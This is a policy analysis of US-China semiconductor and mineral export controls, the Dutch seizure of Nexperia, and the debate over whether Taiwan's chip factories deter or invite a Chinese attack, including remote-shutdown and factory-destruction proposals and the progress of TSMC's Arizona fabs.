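*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce that October, the two governments had what The Business Times calls a tacit understanding that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals. This lasted about a year. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and then Washington issued the remote access rule.

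Indium phosphide affects AI more directly. Data centres use lasers made from it to send data between chips as light. Chen and Mo (2026), in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, report that the head of Coherent, an American maker of optical parts, travelled to China with Trump in May. Three sources told them that one of his aims was to discuss slow export licensing.

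Sumitomo of Japan and AXT of the United States make almost 80% of the world's indium phosphide wafers, but AXT makes most of its own in China. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* reports that the American firm Lumentum was shipping more than 30% less than its customers wanted in July 2026. Much of that shortage comes from the AI boom, and suppliers would have struggled to keep up even if China had not required licences. China can still worsen the shortage by approving licences slowly, which is harder to call an attack than an outright ban. The suspension that Beijing extended in November does not cover indium phosphide.

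### The Dutch takeover of Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which cost a few cents each. A car needs hundreds of them. Nexperia grew out of the Dutch firm Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018.

The United States put Wingtech on its blacklist in December 2024. Dutch court papers show that in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, to escape the restrictions. When BIS extended the blacklist to subsidiaries at the end of September, Nexperia would have come under it automatically.

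On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law written for emergencies such as war, for the first time. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. The government feared that Zhang would move technology and production out of Europe, and it denied acting on American instructions. Nexperia's European managers had also gone to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that handles disputes over company management. The court suspended Zhang and put the voting rights in Wingtech's shares under independent control.

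China needed only four days to respond. On 4 October it stopped Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting finished chips.

The Dutch had taken control of Nexperia's headquarters, and with it the European factories that made the silicon wafers. But about 70% of the chips from those factories went to China for packaging, mostly at Dongguan in the south, where workers cut the wafers into chips, sealed them and tested them. A Dutch order had no force in Dongguan. Managers and workers there were subject to Chinese law, and Chinese customs officials decided what could leave the country.

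The Dutch headquarters then controlled the supply of European wafers, and the Chinese unit controlled most of the packaging. In late October the headquarters stopped sending wafers to the plant in Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit had ignored its instructions. Until the two sides found other suppliers, the Dutch could finish only about 30% of their chips, and the Chinese plant would run out of European wafers to package. Because a chip needs both a wafer and packaging, each side could disrupt the other's production but could not sustain its own.

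Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to halt production of some cars and that Mercedes-Benz was among the companies looking for alternatives. These cheap chips are easy to copy in principle, but a carmaker has to test a new supplier's parts before using them, which can take months.

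After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, Beijing lifted the export ban and Washington suspended its subsidiary rule. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks, and called the suspension a show of goodwill.

This did not give Wingtech back control of Nexperia, because the minister had no power over the court's measures. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept those measures in place and ordered an investigation, as Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) reports. The court found signs that Zhang, expecting sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues.

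A court in Dongguan then sided with Wingtech and froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that the order has no effect in China. Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70% of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

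The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are asking investors whether they would buy a stake in it. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech claims that they have proposed separating the Chinese operations. In practice, the Chinese operations and the rest of Nexperia stopped working as one company when wafer shipments between them stopped.

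Both halves of Nexperia also had reason to replace what they had lost. The Chinese unit sought wafers from Chinese suppliers, and in November 2025 it accused the headquarters of planning to spend $300 million to expand a plant in Malaysia. This is race entry on a small scale, and replacing lost supply is much more feasible with diodes than with AI chips. The takeover probably kept some technology and production in Europe, but it did little to slow China, which could already make simple chips.

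### Why China retaliated elsewhere

Japan responded to the American oil embargo of 1941 by going to war for another supply. China has had milder options because the United States and Europe also depend on goods it controls. It could hurt them by stopping a few shipments, without retaking Nexperia's headquarters or building its own ASML.

The speed of these responses suggests that Beijing had prepared them. It banned mineral sales one day after the American rules of December 2024 and blocked Nexperia's exports four days after the Dutch order. A new chip industry takes a decade or more to build, so someone who judges a seizure by its first few months will see plenty of retaliation but almost no sign of a rival joining the race.

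Chinese retaliation led the Dutch minister and the American government each to suspend an order that was only weeks old. But the American government kept its main chip controls, which it thought more important, and the Dutch court kept Zhang out of Nexperia because its judges don't negotiate with the Chinese government. A government that wants to keep what it has seized might therefore prefer to leave the decision to a court, though this also makes it harder to negotiate a way out.

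The United States and China are restrained by their dependence on each other's supplies, but only while that dependence lasts. Suppose a new chip restriction would benefit the United States by 25 units and Chinese retaliation would harm it by 40. The United States should hold back if it thinks retaliation is more than 62.5% likely. If new mines and refineries elsewhere cut the harm to 20, it should impose the restriction even if retaliation is certain. Likewise, China has less reason to hold back as it makes more of its own chips. Each country's efforts to protect itself from a cut-off therefore also make it more willing to impose one.

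## Taiwan's chip factories as a shield or a target

The United States and China both depend on chip factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. Some analysts think this dependence protects Taiwan, because a war would stop the factories and hurt both countries. Others think American export controls have left China with less to lose, and that China now has a reason to attack before production moves to Arizona. Which view is right depends partly on whether China would want to use the factories or only to stop the United States from using them.

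### What an invader could use

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factory "not operable", in an interview quoted by Collins and Erickson. The factory depends on American suppliers as well as Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (2023), by the analyst David Sacks, points to three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make the machines that lay down microscopically thin layers of material and find tiny defects. Sacks argues that without American support, China couldn't even maintain the equipment it captured.

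The factories would probably decline over some months rather than stop at once, since an invader could use up stored chemicals and strip some machines to repair others. The invader would also need the engineers. Collins and Erickson think workers might refuse to cooperate, quietly damage equipment or simply take less care. Small lapses matter because an advanced chip goes through roughly 1,000 steps. Raising the share of chips ruined at each step from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would cut the share that survive all the steps from about 90% to 37%.

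In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) doubts these problems would last. He expects Chinese engineers to find a good enough solution eventually, as they did with an older generation of lithography machines.

China could also find a low output "good enough," since Huawei will probably make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If China could get captured factories to produce even a tenth of what they now make for Nvidia, it would gain more than twice Huawei's output, though it would still need memory to go with the processors. An embargo would therefore have to be nearly complete to make the factories worthless to China.

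Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the extreme ultraviolet machines if China invaded. According to McKinney's summary, the Dutch government has practised for this. The threat is more believable with a foreign company and government involved, because they would lose less than Taiwan by carrying it out.

But a remote command has to reach the machines. McKinney notes that 15 fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and that China could cut them before invading. He considers Taiwan's satellite backup inadequate, partly because it is easy to jam. ASML could instead program the machines to stop unless they regularly receive a permission code, but then a long internet failure could halt the factories in peacetime.

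The reported switch also covers only the most advanced lithography machines, so older production lines could keep running. A locked machine would still be intact, and Chinese engineers would have years to try to unlock it. A remote shutdown would probably delay China's use of the factories, but the switch is weak evidence that China could never use them.

### Stopping the factories without taking them

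If China only wanted to deprive the United States of chips, it wouldn't need a working factory, or even soldiers in Taiwan. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which China cut off nearly all of Taiwan's imports of liquefied natural gas. FDD (2025) concluded that the island would lose half its electrical grid capacity. Taiwan's leaders would eventually have to choose between powering homes and hospitals or chip factories.

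Most of the obstacles to capturing the factories for their chips do not hinder an invader that wants to stop production. Missing parts, unwilling engineers and a remote shutdown all help it do so.

Denial would still take years to put China ahead. Suppose American AI compute starts at 1 unit and would normally grow to 3.3 in a year, with new chips adding 2.3. If Taiwan's factories stopped and other factories could supply only a tenth of those chips each year, American compute would reach 1.23 after one year and 1.69 after three. If Chinese compute started at 0.2 and doubled every year, it would reach 1.6 after three years and overtake American compute in the fourth. That growth rate is generous to China, which would be making its own chips during a war or under heavy sanctions.

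Stopping Taiwan's chip factories would come too late if American companies already had enough chips to build AGI. If AGI were 15 years away, the United States would have time to build replacement factories. Stopping production would help China most if AGI needed several more years of new chips, and Chinese leaders would have to be fairly confident that it did to start a war for this reason.

### The shield argument

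The phrase "silicon shield" dates from at least 2000, when the journalist Craig Addison used it in a newspaper article. McKinney describes the original idea as the United States protecting Taiwan's chips as it had protected Kuwait's oil. Later versions added that China needed the chips too, so it would hesitate to start a war that would cut off the supply.

The shield can restrain Beijing only if China needs Taiwan's chips, has no good substitute and expects a war to cut off the supply. China's leaders must also care enough about the economic damage to put off a political goal. A Brookings policy brief, which argues that the United States should not fight for Taiwan, accepts much of this and says that China's dependence on TSMC probably deters an attack for now.

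The long peace is only weak evidence that Taiwan's chip factories deter an invasion. China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, but McKinney dates the importance of the island's chip industry to the past 25 years. Something else must have prevented an invasion for the first 50 years, most obviously the difficulty of crossing the strait and the danger of fighting the United States, and both have remained since then.

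Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts the American half of the argument. In an October 2026 interview reported by NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site, he questioned whether any country would send troops purely for chips. He thought allies might help for other reasons, such as Taiwan's position in the chain of islands off the Chinese coast. He also said TSMC dislikes being called a shield because attackers usually hit the shield first.

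### The target argument

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip production stopped, because they keep the best Taiwanese chips from China. Meanwhile, American AI companies depend on those chips for their lead. If Beijing believed the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, attacking Taiwan could look like a way to both achieve unification and slow American AI.

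The argument holds only if more compute produces much better AI and the United States has no quick replacement for Taiwan's factories. Chinese leaders must also believe that the AI race is decisive, that they are losing it, and that war would leave China better placed to catch up, even after the damage and sanctions.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that Taiwan is fundamentally a political issue for Beijing and that politics will remain the main influence on its decision. It is unclear whether Xi Jinping thinks AGI is near. China seems to be focusing on using AI in robots and other applications, and may be betting that AGI is overhyped. It also has a weak economy and an army with little recent combat experience.

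Their claim about China's declining stake looks stronger now than it did in August 2025. China was still getting nearly half of its AI computing power from rented or smuggled chips, by the Institute for Progress's estimate, so it depended on TSMC despite the controls. The November 2026 rule restricts much of the renting. Taiwan also plans to criminalise unauthorised exports of advanced AI chips and servers to China but has given no date, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* (2026).

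China still has other reasons to keep the factories running. Its manufacturers use Taiwanese chips in phones, cars and other products that the AI controls mostly don't cover. The shield has therefore weakened most in AI, where the target argument applies.

McKinney is on the other side of the debate but reaches a similar conclusion about controls. He wants China to fear losing Taiwan's chips, and points out that China can't lose in a war the chips that controls have already denied it in peacetime. If China then fails to make good substitutes, capturing TSMC may look like its only way to get ahead. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, publicly called for seizing TSMC to protect China's industrial security. Her remark shows that the idea has circulated in China, but not that its leaders share it.

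### The proposal to destroy the factories

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invades. They think China's army could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so threats to defeat an invasion are losing credibility. They want China to expect that even a successful invasion would leave it worse off.

Under the plan, an automatic mechanism might destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed, and allies would prepare to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants in mainland China, including SMIC's in Shanghai. The United States would prepare sanctions on chip sales to China, and Taiwan would plan a long resistance to occupation. McKinney and Harris also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't support Taiwanese independence, so that China has less reason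 to give up on the status quo.

The automatic mechanism is meant to solve the problem that Dixit found in Spence's threat of a price war. Once Chinese troops had landed, destroying the factories would no longer prevent the invasion and would ruin the people who had to live with the results. China might therefore expect Taiwan's leaders not to carry out the threat. But an automatic trigger could also go off by mistake. If the chance of this were 1% each year, there would be an 18% chance of losing the factories this way within 20 years. Remote shutdown is safer because ASML could undo it.

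Many people in Taiwan reacted badly to the idea of destroying the factories. In a reply published by Taiwan News, Harris and McKinney acknowledged critics' disbelief that anyone would ask them to sacrifice their most lucrative industry. In 2023 Taiwan's defence minister said the country would not let the United States blow up TSMC. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying the factories could weaken Taiwan's defence, because Taiwan needs advanced chips to make missiles, and favours a chip embargo instead.

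Sacks, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises three objections to destroying Taiwan's chip factories. First, China would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming society, so the prospect of gaining or losing TSMC would change little. Second, talk of destroying the factories helps Chinese propaganda. In March 2023 China's foreign minister asked why the United States was secretly making a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Third, destroying the factories is unnecessary, because they would stop without American equipment and service.

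McKinney and Harris reply that they never proposed destroying anything before an invasion and never claimed that China wants Taiwan for its chips. They also think a war between the United States and China would hurt the Taiwanese more than losing the factories would. McKinney answers Sacks's first objection by asking why China has not already invaded. If China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and held back, the harm it would suffer from invading must matter to it, and the loss of chips can be part of that harm. This is a good answer, though it doesn't show that chips are a large part of the harm.

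He is also right that an embargo is less certain than destruction. China might hope that Western governments would eventually resume supplies, and that hope weakens the threat. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney thinks her objection implies a willingness to buy chips from occupied Taiwan, which China would welcome.

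A more serious weakness is that the threat works only against an invader that wants the chips. If China mainly wanted to stop American AI, Taiwan would be threatening to do what China wanted. McKinney and Harris's proposal was better suited to 2021, when they wrote it, before the main controls and before many governments took the AI race seriously.

Their historical example has a similar limit. Sweden threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. But Sweden kept selling ore to Germany, which gave Germany something to lose and little need to invade. Taiwan would make the same threat while it and the United States were cutting China's supply of chips.

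### How far production has moved

On 4 December 2026 President Trump attended the ground-breaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) puts the planned investment at $265 billion, up from $12 billion when TSMC announced the project in 2020. The plan includes ten fabs and two advanced packaging plants, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), but most of them have not been built yet.

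| Arizona plant | Progress by early December 2026 | Start of large-scale production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (4-nanometre process) | Operating | Late 2024 |
| Second fab (3-nanometre) | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab (2-nanometre and later) | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab (2-nanometre family) | Under construction | No date |
| Fifth phase | Ground-breaking | No date |
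| TSMC's first packaging plant | Under construction | Before 2029 |
| Packaging plant owned by the American firm Amkor | Due for completion in mid-2027 | Early 2028 |

The first fab already makes a lot of chips. At the ceremony, AMD's chief executive said her company had shipped millions of server processors made there, and Apple's Tim Cook expected more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* ("TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona factory"). These totals are a poor measure of AI chip output, because phone chips are much smaller and easier to package than the largest AI processors.

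Packaging is still the main gap. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and Apple in Arizona but sends much of the output to Taiwan for packaging, according to Herald Business' *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”* ("TSMC to build packaging plant in Arizona before 2029"). If Arizona could make a fifth of the processors American companies needed but package only a twentieth, it could supply only a twentieth as finished chips in a crisis. American dependence on Taiwan may therefore fall quite suddenly when the packaging plants open.

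TSMC began mass production with its 2-nanometre process in Taiwan in late 2025 and is building several more factories for it, according to LatestLY's *TSMC Advances Arizona Fab 2 Mass Production to Second Half of 2027* (2026). Arizona will start making 3-nanometre chips nearly five years after Taiwan did. The only Arizona fab now operating can't make Nvidia's Rubin processors, because they use a 3-nanometre process.

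Mint's *India must increase investment in research and development*, from October 2026, says Taiwan makes nearly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. That figure has barely changed since January 2022, when bdnews24's *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* gave 90%. "Most advanced" refers to different products at different times, so the figure is a poor measure of how much production has moved. No public figure gives Taiwan's exact share of AI processors, but that share is clearly still very high.

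Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States in the next few years, but that projects under way would give the United States only about 10% of world chip output by 2030. Brookings cites an industry estimate that the country could make about 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032. TSMC has given no timetable for the latest $100 billion of its investment and says the pace will depend on demand, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026).

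David Feith, a former White House national security official, is more cautious. At a forum in Taipei in June, he called Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He also warned that problems with factory permits could limit Taiwanese investment in the United States.

### Does moving production invite an attack?

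Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think American dependence on Taiwan's chip industry gives China a shrinking opportunity to harm American AI by stopping Taiwan's factories. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent before 2030. Once it does, stopping the factories would do less harm, so China would have less reason to attack them. But if China knows its opportunity is shrinking, it may decide to attack sooner.

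Whether the window matters depends on how close China already is to attacking. Suppose China would lose 100 units from a war, and would gain 20 from stopping American chip supplies now but only 5 once production has moved. If China values unification at 60, the total benefit of attacking is 80 now and 65 later, so it doesn't attack at either time. If it values unification at 85, the benefit is 105 now and 90 later, so it would attack now but not once production has moved.

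Other changes could outweigh this. If China's army keeps improving, the cost of war might fall to 80 by the time production has moved. In the second case, China would then make a net gain of 10 by attacking later, compared with 5 now, so it would wait. Waiting also leaves open the possibility that Taiwan eventually accepts unification without a war.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan could make an invasion less dangerous for China if it made the United States less willing to fight. The Brookings brief argues for both more chipmaking in the United States and no commitment to defend Taiwan. Young mentions an even worse possibility for Taiwan, in which the United States responds to an invasion by destroying TSMC's factories there and relying on the ones in Arizona.

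Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries about the opposite effect, that TSMC's American investment could work like a large bribe and draw the United States into a war over Taiwan. This seems less likely in the long run, because Arizona factories that no longer depended on Taiwan would keep working if it fell. While they still depend on Taiwan, a war could stop them too, and Goldstein's concern is more reasonable.

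The period before the American packaging plants open is probably the most dangerous, especially if Washington keeps tightening controls in the meantime. Opening those plants sooner would shorten that period more than announcing a sixth or seventh fab would.

### What war games have tested

No published war game or expert survey seems to have measured how much the AI race would affect China's decision to attack Taiwan. Several exercises come close, but each leaves out an important part of the question.

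The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 26 iterations of a game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, covering many scenarios, according to its *Report Launch*. The results suggested that energy was Taiwan's weakest point and that a blockade could easily escalate. The game began after Xi had decided to act in 2028. The summary published by Small Wars Journal (2025) lists a long-held plan, internal pressures and a provocation by Taiwan as his possible motives, and does not mention AI among them. The game can therefore help predict the effects of a blockade, but not whether AI would make one more likely.

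In an earlier game, held in April 2021, the Center for a New American Security had players explore how China could gain control over Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war (CNAS, 2022). The bdnews24 article reports the game's conclusion that China could use economic pressure, cyberattacks and other covert methods to seize or harm the industry. But the game took place 18 months before the first broad American export controls, when China could still buy the best AI chips, so players today might well behave differently.

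RAND has also run an exercise on Taiwan's dominance in chips, with American officials and representatives of chip-using industries. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND series, in which participants face a crisis involving AGI and consider how the United States should respond. Neither can reveal much about Chinese motives, since the participants advise or represent the American side.

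A better test would give several teams playing China the same military situation but different beliefs about AI. Some would hear that AGI was decades away, and others that the United States would reach it in two years. If the second group attacked much more often, that would support the argument that the chip factories make Taiwan a target, though war games provide only limited evidence.

### How the United States, Japan and South Korea might respond

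Predictions about what other governments would do after an attack are mostly guesswork. The United States has deliberately left open whether it would fight for Taiwan, and no one can know in advance how its leaders would decide if they risked nuclear war. It would almost certainly impose sanctions and spend more on chip factories at home. Brookings expects it to recover from losing TSMC faster than China would, because American companies own the designs and the design software. This is plausible, but the United States would still need years to build enough factories and packaging plants.

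Brookings also predicts that Japan and South Korea would respond to a Chinese takeover by arming heavily. McKinney and Harris suggest that the United States use that possibility as a threat, by warning China that an attack could lead Washington to let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. Under Jervis's account of the security dilemma, some rearmament is likely, since both Japan and South Korea are close to China and depend on nearby sea routes. Whether either would build nuclear weapons is much harder to predict. Either government might build them because it no longer trusted American protection, or decide against it because a bomb could provoke the attack it feared.

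South Korea and Japan would probably respond differently over chips too. South Korea's Samsung could gain many of TSMC's customers, but Samsung and SK Hynix also have large memory factories in China. Beijing could take control of those by legal order, much as the Dutch did with Nexperia, so Seoul would have a reason to be cautious about joining an embargo. Japan has fewer leading chip factories that could replace Taiwan's, but its control of specialised chemicals would give it great influence over whether captured factories could run. Neither country has had to make this choice, and they might respond very differently to an invasion than to a blockade that China could lift in return for concessions.
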